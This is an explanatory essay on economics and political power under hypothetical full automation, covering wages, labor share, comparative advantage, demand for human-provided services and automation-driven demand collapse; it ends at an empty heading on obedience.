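# What humans would still be needed for in a fully automated economy

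## What people might still offer when machines can do all the work

Full automation is a hypothetical state in which machines can do every task as well as humans at lower cost, except tasks where being human is part of the product. A machine could run a warehouse, draft a contract or set a broken leg for less than a person would charge, but it could not replace the priest in a parish that wants a human one. Economists and political theorists use this hypothetical to ask about power as well as income, including whether people would still have anything that firms, governments and the wealthy need once nobody needs human work.

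Nothing like a fully automated economy exists yet. American unemployment stood at 4% in November 2026, after a year of low layoffs, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But they found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers, mostly because firms hired fewer of them. They call this finding descriptive rather than causal, and it weakens when they control for education. AI has taken over tasks faster than it has replaced workers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a statement by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of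 the code the company merged as of November 2026. This figure is Anthropic's own count, and it measures the work handed to AI rather than job losses.

### Why work has brought bargaining power

Since industrialization, the powerful have needed ordinary people's labor. When workers stopped together, the owner lost income as well as the workers. Governments taxed wages and the spending that wages paid for, which gave them a reason to keep the population educated and healthy. They also filled their armies by conscription, which gave them a reason to keep conscripts and their families loyal. (Britain began conscripting men in 1916 and gave nearly all men the vote in 1918, though how much conscription contributed to this is debatable.) *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose influence as institutions stop needing them, considers what citizens contribute to the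 state through tax revenue, the security apparatus and the legal system. In each case people have leverage, meaning they can win concessions by threatening to withhold something the other side needs and cannot get elsewhere.

If machines did all the work, people would still have four other roles. They are customers, so a family that switches supermarkets moves revenue from one business to another. They are a source of consent, as when a driver pays a parking fine without an officer standing at the door. They are onlookers in contests for status, since a vintage sports car does less for its owner if no neighbor ever sees it. They also provide what the economist Philip Trammell calls human-intrinsic goods, which are goods and services that buyers value partly because a human makes or provides them. For example, a couple might hire a wedding singer even though they could play a recording. The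 economist Alex Imas calls the part of the economy that produces such goods the relational sector. Korinek and Juelfs had earlier written about "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022).

It is easy to show that someone would value people in each of these roles, but harder to determine whether people could gain anything by refusing to fill them.

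### A wage, a share and a threat

People who discuss the future of work often confuse a positive wage, a high labor share and leverage. A positive wage means only that someone will pay something for an hour of a person's time. People could still find work under full automation, because pay can fall until a person costs no more than the machine. The labor share is the fraction of an economy's total income paid for human work. It can shrink while wages hold steady if other incomes grow.

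An economic model by Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, shows how a wage can survive when the share and the leverage do not. Restrepo supposes that people have learned how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work, and that computing power is scarce at any moment but grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy or feeding people, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. An economy cannot keep growing unless its bottleneck work expands or becomes ever more expensive; supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows. In his model machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, with people perhaps still doing some of it alongside them. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

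output = A × (Q + H)

Output in the fully automated economy is A(Q + H), where Q is the economy's stock of computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replicate everything that people do, and A is the output that one unit of computing power yields. Before automation, human work and machines can multiply each other, so more machines make each worker more valuable. Afterwards the two are only added together, and people are one more source of the computing power that the economy already has in bulk.

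A worker's wage is then A times the computing power that the worker saves. It stays above zero because computing power always has some other use. The labor share is H / (Q + H), which approaches zero as Q grows and H does not. When Q equals H, workers receive half of all income. When Q is ninety-nine times H, they receive 1%, though each worker's wage is unchanged. Restrepo's long-run figures are far more lopsided, with human brainpower at billions of people times 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, while the machines' total could reach 10⁵⁴.

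Workers' bargaining power shrinks along with labor's share of income. If half of all workers walked out when that share was 1%, output would fall by half a percent, and the owners of the machines might well prefer that loss to a concession. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas in the world he models "we would not be missed."

Outside this model, workers' share of income and their bargaining power need not rise and fall together. A few hundred harbor pilots earn a negligible part of national income but can still close a port. In a poor country with few machines and many workers, wages may make up a large part of national income even though any one laborer who asks for more loses the job to someone else. Capital owners have a separate kind of claim on income, which rests on property law rather than on anyone's need for them.

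### What comparative advantage guarantees

A common reply to worries about wages is comparative advantage, the principle, usually credited to the economist David Ricardo, that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at making everything. The gain comes from differences in how much of one thing each party gives up to make another. Suppose that in an hour a machine can translate 1,000 pages or make 100 drawings, and a person can translate 5 pages or make 2 drawings. The machine's owner gives up 10 pages of translation for each drawing the machine makes, while the person gives up only 2.5. Both therefore gain if the person draws and trades each drawing for between 2.5 and 10 translated pages. At 6 pages a drawing, the person gets 12 pages for an hour's work instead of 5, and the owner gives up 6 pages for each drawing instead of 10.

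Gains from trade don't guarantee that a person can earn enough to eat. The two drawings a person makes in an hour save the owner one-fiftieth of a machine-hour, so the owner will pay at most one-fiftieth of what a machine-hour costs. If a machine-hour rents for $5, the human wage cannot exceed 10 cents an hour. If the rent drops to 50 cents, the ceiling drops to one cent, even though there are still gains from trade. The economist Anton Korinek told Pethokoukis (2022), in *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, that the theory implies both sides can benefit from an exchange but doesn't guarantee terms good enough to live on.

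Better bargaining would not help much either. Restrepo notes that when one trading partner is large enough, it keeps making both goods, and its own production costs set their relative price. In the example, that price is 10 pages a drawing. This is the best price the person could have hoped for, and the wage is still one-fiftieth of a machine-hour.

Korinek and Juelfs trace the confusion to an assumption in trade theory. Economists who study trade usually take a country's workers as given and ask how best to use them, however little they earn, without asking whether the work covers the cost of keeping the workers alive. Korinek and Juelfs take that cost into account. They call labor economically redundant, in the strong sense, if producers could replace any amount of it with extra machines that yield at least as much output and cost less than the workers' bare subsistence. They borrow the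 economist Wassily Leontief's comparison between the future of workers and that of farm horses after the tractor. A horse presumably still had a comparative advantage in something, but farmers stopped keeping horses when the feed cost more than the work was worth.

The change could come within a working lifetime even where machines are very expensive at first. Korinek and Juelfs suppose, by analogy with the long fall in the price of computing, that the cost of replacing a worker halves every two years. At that rate, a replacement that costs $1 billion today would cost $1,000 after about twenty halvings, or 40 years.

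Restrepo is more hopeful about the level of pay, though not about its share of income. He argues that workers as a group cannot end up earning less than before, because some of them could always set up a zone without the new technology and produce there what they used to produce. In a competitive economy, setting up such a zone cannot raise total output, so their work outside it must already be worth at least as much. The argument applies to total wages, not each person's, and it assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If growing food also takes land and energy, people in the zone have to outbid the owners of machines for both, and total wages could fall. Restrepo thinks the loss would be limited, because the same machines would help to expand the supply of energy and land. Korinek and Juelfs think wages would probably fall faster than the cost of subsistence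 if machines keep improving relative to people at turning energy and raw materials into output. They disagree about how hourly wages will compare with the price of what people need to live, which comparative advantage does not determine.

### Four questions about leverage

A living wage would still not be leverage. For any role that people might keep, four questions decide whether it gives them bargaining power:

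1. Does someone powerful want what people provide?
2. Can that party get it without humans?
3. Can people withhold it together?
4. How many people does it take?

A powerful party here means one with something to concede, such as an employer, a government or a rich buyer. People with little money may want a lot from one another and trade often among themselves without winning concessions from anyone else. A powerful party can do without humans even if the substitute is worse, as long as it would rather accept the substitute than make concessions.

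Large groups tend to fail at withholding something together, because each member would rather let the others go without pay and governments can penalize refusal. The number of people needed also matters, because only those people can gain leverage by refusing. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy in which a worker has to press the machines' on-switch every morning. Human labor is essential there, yet the market wage can be below subsistence, because more labor adds very little beyond that small task. If an economy needed ten thousand particular people, they might do very well, but that would not help the billions of others.

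Factory labor in 1900 does well on most of these questions. Mill owners wanted it badly because idle looms and furnaces earned nothing. Machines could not supply it, since steam had replaced much of the muscle but people still had to feed, watch and mend the equipment. Owners could, however, find other workers. At Homestead, Pennsylvania, in 1892, Carnegie Steel restarted its mill with replacements while the state militia stood guard, and the union there collapsed. Refusing to work therefore worked only when enough people joined in and could hold out, which took organization, money and some tolerance from the government. In 1902, well over 100,000 Pennsylvania coal miners stayed out for five months, until President Theodore Roosevelt, with winter coming, pressed the mine owners into arbitration. The miners won higher pay and shorter hours.

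Factories employed millions of workers in each of the big industrial countries, so a concession to labor reached a large part of the population. An owner in 1900 had to find new strikebreakers for every strike, among people who might later strike themselves. With full automation, an owner could use machines instead.

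## The view that people will keep paying for other people

Several economists think buyers care who provides a large and growing share of what they buy, so spending on people would hold up even where machines could do the same job for less. This doesn't apply to steel girders, and a steel company can replace strikers with machines because its customers don't care who rolled the steel. Alex Imas, a professor at the University of Chicago and director of AGI economics at the AI company Google DeepMind, sets out the argument in detail in *What will be scarce?* (2026). He begins with Starbucks, which spent several years automating its coffee-making and running its cafés with fewer workers, then decided this was a mistake and now hires more baristas per store. One chain's change of strategy is weak evidence, but Imas thinks a whole economy could move the same way.

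### From cheap goods to human company

Imas starts with commodities, by which he means products whose value doesn't depend on who made them, such as phones or tables. Automation makes commodities cheaper, so households' real incomes rise even if their pay does not. Households then shift their spending toward goods with a high income elasticity, which measures how much spending on a good rises as buyers get richer. If a good's elasticity is 1.5, a household whose income rises by 10% spends about 15% more on it, so the good takes up a larger share of the budget. Imas expects many of these goods to be human-intrinsic, partly because people want things that others cannot have. As spending on them grows, jobs would move into the relational sector.

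Suppose a family spends $60,000 a year, with $48,000 going to things that machines will come to make and $12,000 to services it wants from a person. Automation then halves the price of the machine-made things. The family can now buy everything it bought before for $36,000, which leaves $24,000. If it spends all of that on more machine-made things, people still receive 20% of its budget. If it spends half of the $24,000 on people, their share doubles to 40%. This example assumes the family still has $60,000 to spend, which is a large assumption if the money came from wages.

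Farming went through a similar change. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and less than 2% do today. Farms now produce far more food, but people can only eat so much, so food's share of spending fell and workers moved into factories and later into services. Economists call this movement of spending and jobs between sectors structural change, and explain it partly by prices and partly by incomes.

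The explanation based on prices is Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described with William Bowen in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes to perform a piece by Haydn as it did in Haydn's day, while a factory worker produces many times more per hour. The players' pay has to rise anyway, or they would leave for better-paid work, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. People therefore spend a growing share of their money on services that nobody can speed up. This is usually a complaint about the cost of hospitals and schools. Imas credits the writer Saffron Huang with the point that it would be good news under heavy automation, because the expensive services are the ones that still employ people.

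Full automation would remove part of Baumol's mechanism, however. The violinist's pay rose because factories and offices competed for workers, and she couldn't leave for a job there once they stopped hiring people. Concerts would still become more expensive relative to machine-made goods, because those goods would get cheaper. But her pay could rise only if listeners competed for her time, so the argument would depend on what buyers want.

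Imas therefore relies more on incomes. He cites a 2021 *Econometrica* paper by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who estimated that rising incomes account for over 75% of the structural change they observed and changing prices for about a quarter. Imas argues that if incomes matter this much, spending would move toward whatever people want more of as they get richer, even if machines improved at the same pace in every sector.

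The estimate does not show that richer people want services from humans in particular. For most of the history it covers, only people could provide haircuts, lessons and nursing, so it is unclear from that history whether buyers cared that a person did the work.

### What richer households buy

Household budgets offer some support for Imas. The economist Joachim Hubmer found that richer American households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labor-intensive goods and services. Trammell explains, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), that this means goods with a high labor share along the whole supply chain, so a restaurant meal includes the work of the farmer and the truck driver as well as the cook. (Hubmer also found that new technology has pushed the American labor share down by more than this preference has pushed it up.)

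Imas adds figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2022 Consumer Expenditure Survey. The richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth. The ratios were much larger for eating out, entertainment and education, so rich households spent a larger share of their budgets on these categories than poor households did. He also points to billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and art and eat food picked and cooked by hand.

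But people may buy labor-intensive goods for reasons other than wanting a human involved. A rich household may employ a gardener only because no machine yet does the job as cheaply, and it may pay for college mainly to get the degree. Imas's estimate that the more relational categories of spending already employ nearly 50 million Americans, or roughly three in ten workers, has a similar problem. It counts people in education, care, hospitality and similar fields whether or not their customers would pay extra to keep a human.

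Jobs that machines could already do are a better test of this view. Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, gives examples in *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*. Edwin Votey invented the player piano in 1895, and recorded music has competed with live music for about as long. Yet hotels and bars still hire pianists, and more than 200,000 Americans work as musicians or composers, the most since at least 1850. Restaurants have had tabletop tablets for ordering and paying since 2013, but the United States still has 1.9 million waiters.

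Both examples are weaker than they look. A reader pointed out beneath Ozimek's essay that the American population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900 and the number of musicians only about two and a half times, so there are now only a little over half as many musicians per head. Restaurants would still need staff to carry plates, which a tablet doesn't do, even if no diner cared for their company. Ozimek's comparison between restaurants is stronger evidence. Expensive restaurants are the least likely to use tablets, and in the most expensive ones diners may have one person to pull out their chairs and another to advise on wine.

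Ozimek admits that the evidence is thin but concludes that the human touch seems to be a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as their incomes rise. Imas's argument requires more than that, because spending on a normal good can rise while its share of the budget falls. If a household's income doubles and its spending on restaurant service rises by half, a 10% share of the budget falls to 7.5%.

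### How a mild preference can take most of the budget

Trammell uses a small example to show that buyers don't have to care much about human work for it to receive nearly all of their spending. He writes a buyer's satisfaction, u, as

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the quantity of goods that machines make and L is the quantity of human work. Even unlimited machine-made goods give the buyer no more than 10 units of satisfaction, because each additional one adds less than the one before. Human work can never add more than 1 unit, and the buyer could live quite happily without any.

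In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit brings. This is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−L for human work. Spending on each is its quantity times its price, so the labor share is

labor share = L × e^−L / (L × e^−L + 10K × e^−K)

Now hold L at 1, because the number of people doesn't grow along with the number of machines, and let K rise.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Value of one more machine-made good | Value of one more unit of human work | Labor share |
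|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.37 | 99% |

One more unit of human work is worth 0.37 to the buyer throughout, but the buyer approaches satiation in machine-made goods, where more of them adds almost nothing. Between K = 5 and K = 10, the quantity of these goods doubles while the value of one more falls by a factor of about 150, so spending on them falls sharply relative to spending on people. A good's share of spending shrinks as it becomes more plentiful if the value of another unit falls by more than half each time the quantity doubles, and stays the same if the value falls by exactly half. At K = 10, machine-made goods provide about 94% of the buyer's satisfaction but account for about 1% of spending.

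Computing has followed this pattern to some extent. Computers perform a huge number of tasks, but AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* notes that households spend only a tiny share of their budgets on computers and software, because the price of computation has fallen so much.

Human work is also a luxury in Trammell's example. At the prices that hold when K is 5, someone with less than 38% of the average budget buys no human work. A person with the average budget spends about half of it on human work, and for the very rich the fraction approaches five-sixths. Hubmer found a similar pattern in household data, though Trammell chose his formula for simplicity and did not estimate it from purchases.

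Restrepo reached the opposite result from the same starting point because his model adds human work to computing power, while buyers in Trammell's example see human work as a different product from anything a machine makes. Trammell thinks economists underrate this possibility because of two common assumptions in their models. The first is that everything the economy makes is a single good that people can either consume or invest, so workers keep a high share of income only if machines can't be built without them. The second is that rich and poor people divide their budgets in the same proportions, which rules out luxuries.

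The example depends on the ceiling staying at 10 units. Trammell expects the labor share to fall in the long run, largely because inventors will keep coming up with new machine-made things for people to want.

### Nurses, teachers and doctors

Concerts and football matches are the easiest human-intrinsic goods to imagine, but they could not employ many people. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas said that ballerinas and other performers are the wrong examples to use. He prefers to think of a job as a bundle of tasks. A doctor fills out insurance forms, calls pharmaceutical companies, works out what is wrong and talks to the patient. Machines could take over everything except delivering the diagnosis and offering support. If patients would pay more for a person to do that part, Imas counts the job as part of the relational sector.

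By this definition, the sector could include nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers, trainers and clergy. Understanding AI's *Seven big advantages human workers have over AI* gives nannies as the clearest example, because a robot might change diapers and give bottles, but babies want and need contact with other people. It also acknowledges that some people already prefer a chatbot therapist or don't think a human one is worth the extra cost.

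A job that still needs a human may employ fewer people. If talking to patients takes ten minutes of a doctor's hour and machines take over the other fifty, the same doctors can see six times as many patients. A hospital would then need fewer doctors unless patients wanted six times as much conversation as they get now, which would be a large increase. They might well want some increase, since many people find that their doctor is in a hurry.

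Imas says that nobody has the data to settle which jobs are relational. He wants researchers to offer people versions of the same service, one fully automated and another that keeps a person for a single task, and measure how much more they would pay for the version with a person. Without such measurements, he told Patel, he can't predict how far the argument extends.

The economist Daniel Susskind identifies three kinds of limits that could leave people with paid work even if machines outperformed them at everything. General equilibrium limits come from comparative advantage. Preference limits apply where buyers care about how something is made or done as well as how good the result is. Moral limits apply where people believe a human ought to do a task, such as sentencing a defendant or deciding to fire a weapon, whatever they would prefer as customers.

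Imas's argument belongs mostly under preference limits, for which Susskind gives several reasons. One is beauty, as when visitors to the Sistine Chapel marvel that a man painted it. Another is achievement. Chess has become more popular since IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because spectators like to watch people push against human limits. A third is empathy. Susskind says machines are already good at understanding what someone feels. But a dying patient may want someone to feel it with them, which Susskind thinks would require a conscious machine.

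Susskind also thinks that each limit could fail. Comparative advantage may leave so little work for people that their wages fall toward zero. Hardly anyone prefers a human no matter how much better the machine is, so a patient who likes her doctor might still switch to a machine that catches cancers the doctor misses. Tastes can change, and listeners may come to admire music because a machine composed it. A moral limit is secure only among people who would insist on a human judge no matter how much fairer a machine's verdicts were. Trammell is even more doubtful about laws that reserve such roles for people, and told Patel that he regards them as transitional.

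### The narrower claim

Imas predicts that in rich countries spending and employment will move toward the relational sector, and that labor will keep a substantial share of the economy. He accepts that labor's share may well shrink, and he thinks land, energy and computing power could also absorb a great deal of income. But the evidence from structural change doesn't show where the decline would stop, so it doesn't establish that labor's share would remain substantial.

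Imas is more worried about poor countries. Many have built their economies on making commodities for richer countries. If rich countries can automate that production at home, poor countries lose their customers before their own people are rich enough to support a large relational sector. He told Patel that it could go better if AI gives these countries new capabilities, as happened with mobile banking, which spread further in Nigeria than in Germany. He called the lack of research on developing countries the biggest gap in what economists are studying, and included himself in the criticism.

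Séb Krier of Google DeepMind also supports this view with conditions. He has argued that provenance, meaning who made something and how, stays scarce even when goods are abundant. But his optimism about employment covers only the next 10 to 20 years, according to *And once they take our jobs*, a reply to him on the forum LessWrong. He also acknowledges that comparative advantage does not by itself ensure that people flourish, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* reports.

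Ozimek expects a surge in demand for fine dining, personal trainers and handmade goods if the country becomes much richer and the government spreads the gains around. He reasonably regards the second condition as a political problem rather than an economic one, but that doesn't make it easy to meet. He also accepts that competition with AI could push the value of many people's work below the lowest pay they would accept. For that case he proposes a wage subsidy, in which the government tops up what employers pay. This works only if employers still want some human work, which Ozimek thinks the human touch guarantees.

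### Income without much leverage

If Imas is right, people do well on the first two of the four questions about leverage. Rich people already want what human chefs, tutors and tailors provide, and a machine can't supply it when the human is part of what they are paying for. But these buyers seldom need a particular person. Under full automation, nearly everyone who wanted a job would look for one in the relational sector, so an employer whose waiters walked out would have plenty of applicants. Imas notes that a tailor or a teacher may still work for a company that owns the business.

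The history of recorded music shows that performers can have leverage over one buyer and none over another, even when audiences value their work. After *The Jazz Singer* brought synchronized sound to feature films in 1927, cinemas stopped needing live musicians. According to EIG, musicians launched the Music Defense League, which spent hundreds of thousands of dollars campaigning against "canned music." The campaign failed. Many people still enjoyed live music, but cinema owners could fill their seats without it.

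Record companies were in a weaker position than the cinemas because they could not make new instrumental records without instrumentalists. In August 1942 the American Federation of Musicians told its members to stop recording. The companies held out by backing singers with choirs, since singers did not belong to the union. The first large label settled in 1943 and the last two in November 1944. All agreed to pay a royalty on records into a union fund for musicians. The union won because it represented most professional instrumentalists and the companies' income depended on their work.

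Most buyers of human company would not depend on it for their income, as record companies and mill owners depended on their workers. If a rich woman's chef and her children's tutor walk out, her home life gets worse, but her data centers keep running and she stays as rich as before. She might raise their pay to get them back, but she seems much less likely to accept higher taxes or give up political influence. Businesses that sell human performances or care do lose revenue in a strike, so their workers could bargain with them, but those businesses may not own much of the economy. Nurses and teachers could disrupt millions of lives by striking, but most of the harm would fall on patients and pupils, and it would sway a government only if the government needed those people's support.

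Imas told Patel that neither his models nor Trammell's include politics, but he said that losing the ability to earn a living would be dangerous because people who depend on a government check are at the mercy of whoever is in power. A job in the relational sector would give them some protection against that, even if they could not use it to demand anything. Most people would be protected only if most people had such jobs, which a high labor share doesn't guarantee. Trammell points out that the share could stay well above zero because a few top entertainers earn enormous sums.

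## The view that firms and governments will still need the many

If the relational sector supported only a minority, most people would need some other protection. One possibility is that the powerful depend on them for something other than work. Companies need customers who can pay, and governments need people who obey, so both might have to keep the population solvent and reasonably content to serve their own interests. This argument does not require anyone to prefer a human waiter or nurse to a machine.

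### Customers without wages

In the usual version of a much-repeated story, Henry Ford II shows the union leader Walter Reuther around an automated car factory in the 1960s. Ford asks how Reuther will get the robots to pay their union dues, and Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy his cars. O'Toole (2014), in *Quote in the News*, reports that Reuther did claim to have had such an exchange, but in the early 1950s and with someone he described only as a company official. The earliest record O'Toole found is connected with a union conference in Detroit in November 1954. The exchange may have happened, but we have only Reuther's word for it, and Ford's name seems to be a later addition.

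Reuther's reply makes more sense for employers as a group than for any one company. When the Ford Motor Company raised pay to $5 a day in 1914, it had about 14,000 employees and made more than 200,000 cars a year. Even if every employee had bought a new Ford every year, they would have bought at most about 7% of its output. The raise seems to have paid off mainly because fewer workers quit.

Later writers applied the point to whole economies. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, finds the argument in books by Martin Ford, who writes about technology, and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Ford argued that an economy built on mass-market production must eventually decline if automation spreads far enough, because wage earners also buy the products. Lanier similarly thought the economy could shrink because most people couldn't afford what the technology could make.

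The argument reached Wall Street in February 2026. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by Citrini Research and Alap Shah (2026), is a fictional financial memo dated June 2028, when American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak. Companies have laid off office workers and put the savings into more AI. Those workers spend less, which hurts sales, so companies cut more staff and buy more AI to protect their profits. Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop with no natural brake. Households that had looked like safe borrowers start to default on their mortgages. Pundits in the story talk about "Ghost GDP," output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy.

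According to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), that week's dip in the stock market may have been the first caused partly by a self-published work of fiction. But a market reaction is poor evidence that the story is plausible, and OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* records that it was presented as "a scenario, not a prediction." The idea of Ghost GDP is also confusing. National accounts record output that somebody buys or that a firm adds to its inventories, so if households are buying less, someone else must be buying more. In the story, part of that spending comes from companies, which keep buying computing power. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the trading firm's objection that owners would spend or reinvest their profits.

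The scenario is also far from full automation. With unemployment at 10.2%, about nine in ten people in the labor force still have jobs, although many have moved to worse ones. This is a severe recession, and readers on LessWrong asked why the government couldn't end it by sending people money. One reader replied that the government could, but that the authors were warning investors it might do too little or act too late.

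### Why no firm would hold back

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a model to show why executives might keep laying off workers even if every one of them could see exactly how the layoffs would destroy their own sales.

Their model has N identical firms, each deciding how many of its jobs to give to AI. Automating a job saves the firm the difference between the wage and what the AI costs. It also reduces spending on the industry's products, because the person who held the job now has less money. The spending lost per automated job is

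ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

where w is the wage, λ is the fraction of their income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the fraction of lost pay that they recover from new jobs or benefits. All the firms sell at the same market price and share the lost sales equally. The firm that automates the job therefore keeps the whole saving but bears only ℓ / N of the loss.

Suppose there are ten firms, a job pays $100 a day, and AI can do it for $60, so a firm saves $40 a day by automating it. Suppose also that workers spend 80% of their income on the industry's products, which makes sense only if the industry represents most of the economy, and that workers who are replaced recover a quarter of their lost pay. Each automated job then reduces spending on the industry's products by 0.8 × 0.75 × $100, or $60 a day, and the automating firm loses $6 of that. The table shows the change in a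 firm's daily profit per job, compared with when no firm automates.

| | The other nine keep their workers | The other nine automate |
|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps its workers | $0 | −$54 |
| The firm automates | +$34 | −$20 |

The firm is $34 better off if it automates, whatever the other nine do. But if all ten automate, each ends up $20 worse off than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by acting selfishly but all of them do worse as a result. Promising not to automate doesn't help, because a firm that expects the others to keep their promises still gains by breaking its own.

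In practice some jobs are harder to automate than others, so firms may stop partway. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas represent this with a cost, k, that makes each additional job harder to hand over than the last. If firms stop partway both when they compete and when they cooperate, the excess share of jobs that they automate is

excess automation = ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k

In their example, AI costs 30% of the wage, and workers spend half their income in the industry and recover 30% of lost pay. Firms in a very competitive industry would then automate twice as many jobs as would maximize their combined profits. They chose these figures to show how the model works and did not estimate them from an actual industry.

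In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, more competition makes excess automation worse, because each firm bears a smaller part of the damage it does. A monopolist bears all of it and so has no reason to automate too much. AI that produces more per task also makes the excess worse. Each firm hopes to use the extra output to take sales from its rivals, but nobody gains market share when all of them try this. Falling wages weaken the incentive to automate, but they also leave the remaining workers with less to spend. If owners spend part of their profits on the industry's products, the excess shrinks but doesn't disappear, at least for the parameter values that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think plausible.

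They also compare possible remedies. A tax on profits changes nothing about which jobs it pays to automate, because a firm that wants the largest profit before tax also wants the largest profit after it. Retraining and giving workers shares in their companies help somewhat. Their preferred remedy is a tax on each automated job equal to the loss that the firm imposes on the others:

tax = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

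In the example above, the tax is $54 a day, so a firm that would have gained $34 by automating a job now loses $20 and keeps the worker. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, and if that helped people find well-paid work, ℓ would fall and so would the tax. Two practical problems are that officials would have to measure how much each firm had automated, and that firms might move the work abroad unless other countries adopted a similar tax.

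Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income, an unconditional payment to everyone, would not slow layoffs either. The payment would give people money to spend and raise firms' sales, as someone worried about disappearing customers would want, but it wouldn't change any firm's reasons for automating. They add that their result applies to a payment from general revenue, and not necessarily to other designs.

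The model shows that firms can need customers without doing anything to keep them. This weakens the expectation that businesses will protect the public out of self-interest, because someone would have to act for all firms at once. The model does not show that this is happening. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a vulnerability, and that layoffs have not yet reached the scale at which falling profits would reveal it.

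The loss to firms also depends on machines being fairly expensive. In the ten-firm example, suppose AI's cost drops from $60 to $10 a day. Automating a job now saves $90 and still costs the industry $60 in sales, so firms' combined profits rise by $30. Even a cartel of all ten would then automate everything. A dollar of wages brings at most a dollar back in sales, and usually less, so when machines cost almost nothing, firms as a group do not make money by paying people to be their customers. A planner who counted workers' income as well as profits might still want fewer layoffs, but out of concern for workers rather than a need for them.

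### When the people with money have enough

Imas asks what happens to total output once machines have replaced most workers. He borrows an example from the economist Tom Cunningham. An island has 100 workers, who catch fish and pick coconuts, and ten owners, who provide the nets and ladders. When nets start to work by themselves, the workers all move to picking coconuts and may even be better off, since fish are now cheap. Then someone invents an automatic coconut picker. The workers have no work left, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. Each owner wants ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items a day, although its machines could produce 10,000.

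His model turns this into numbers using the marginal propensity to consume, which is the fraction of an extra dollar of income that a person spends. Someone's spending becomes someone else's income, part of which they spend in turn, so output is

output = baseline consumption / (1 − average marginal propensity to consume)

where baseline consumption is the part of spending that does not depend on income. Before automation, workers receive 60% of income and spend 0.90 of each extra dollar, while owners receive 40% and spend 0.20. With baseline consumption at 38,

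average = 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62

output = 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100

Automation then cuts the labor share to 5% and prices by 30%. Cheaper goods tempt people to buy more, but many already have enough, so baseline consumption rises only from 38 to 40:

average = 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.235

output = 40 / (1 − 0.235) ≈ 52

Output nearly halves even though the economy could make more than before. Most of the income has moved from people who would spend 90 cents of an extra dollar to people who would spend 20.

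The result depends most on the assumption that baseline consumption rises only to 40. In that case, output falls whenever the labor share drops below about 57%, barely lower than where it started. If cheaper goods raised baseline consumption to 60, the labor share could fall to about 29% before output shrank. With labor at 5%, baseline consumption of about 76 would be enough to keep output at 100. Much of the collapse therefore comes from assuming that people would want hardly anything more after a large price cut.

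Imas also assumes that nobody invests the savings, so the money owners don't spend drops out of the economy. He calls this a strong assumption. Normally, heavy saving would push interest rates down until firms borrowed the money and invested it. A second version allows investment but limits how far interest rates can fall. To keep output at 100, investment would then have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50%, and he doubts that owners would find enough worth building. Output falls to about 37 instead. Both versions assume that owners can't find enough profitable uses for their savings.

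In Trammell's example, satiation led buyers to spend more of their money on people, but on Imas's island, owners who have enough fish and coconuts stop spending. If they hired singers and tutors instead, the workers would have wages again and the collapse might not happen. The prediction of a large relational sector is therefore hard to reconcile with the prediction of disappearing customers, since the first depends on the rich continuing to find things to buy after the point at which the second has them stop.

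Imas thinks AI probably won't shrink the economy, because he expects automation to arrive gradually, people to think of new things to buy, and governments to respond before output starts falling. But he thinks weak demand could still slow growth. He suggests a sovereign wealth fund, a public investment fund that would pay dividends to every citizen, and he wants to bar people from selling their stakes so that nobody ends up with neither wages nor capital.

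Ordinary people may be needed as savers too. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young workers save part of their wages for retirement and those savings pay for the economy's machines. As software lasts longer, firms need fewer programmers, wages fall and people save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and later settles 4.2% below where it began, with 65% less physical capital. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. The decline happens because the money for machines comes from workers' savings, so it would not follow if rich owners saved enough to make up for the fall in those savings.

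### Obedience

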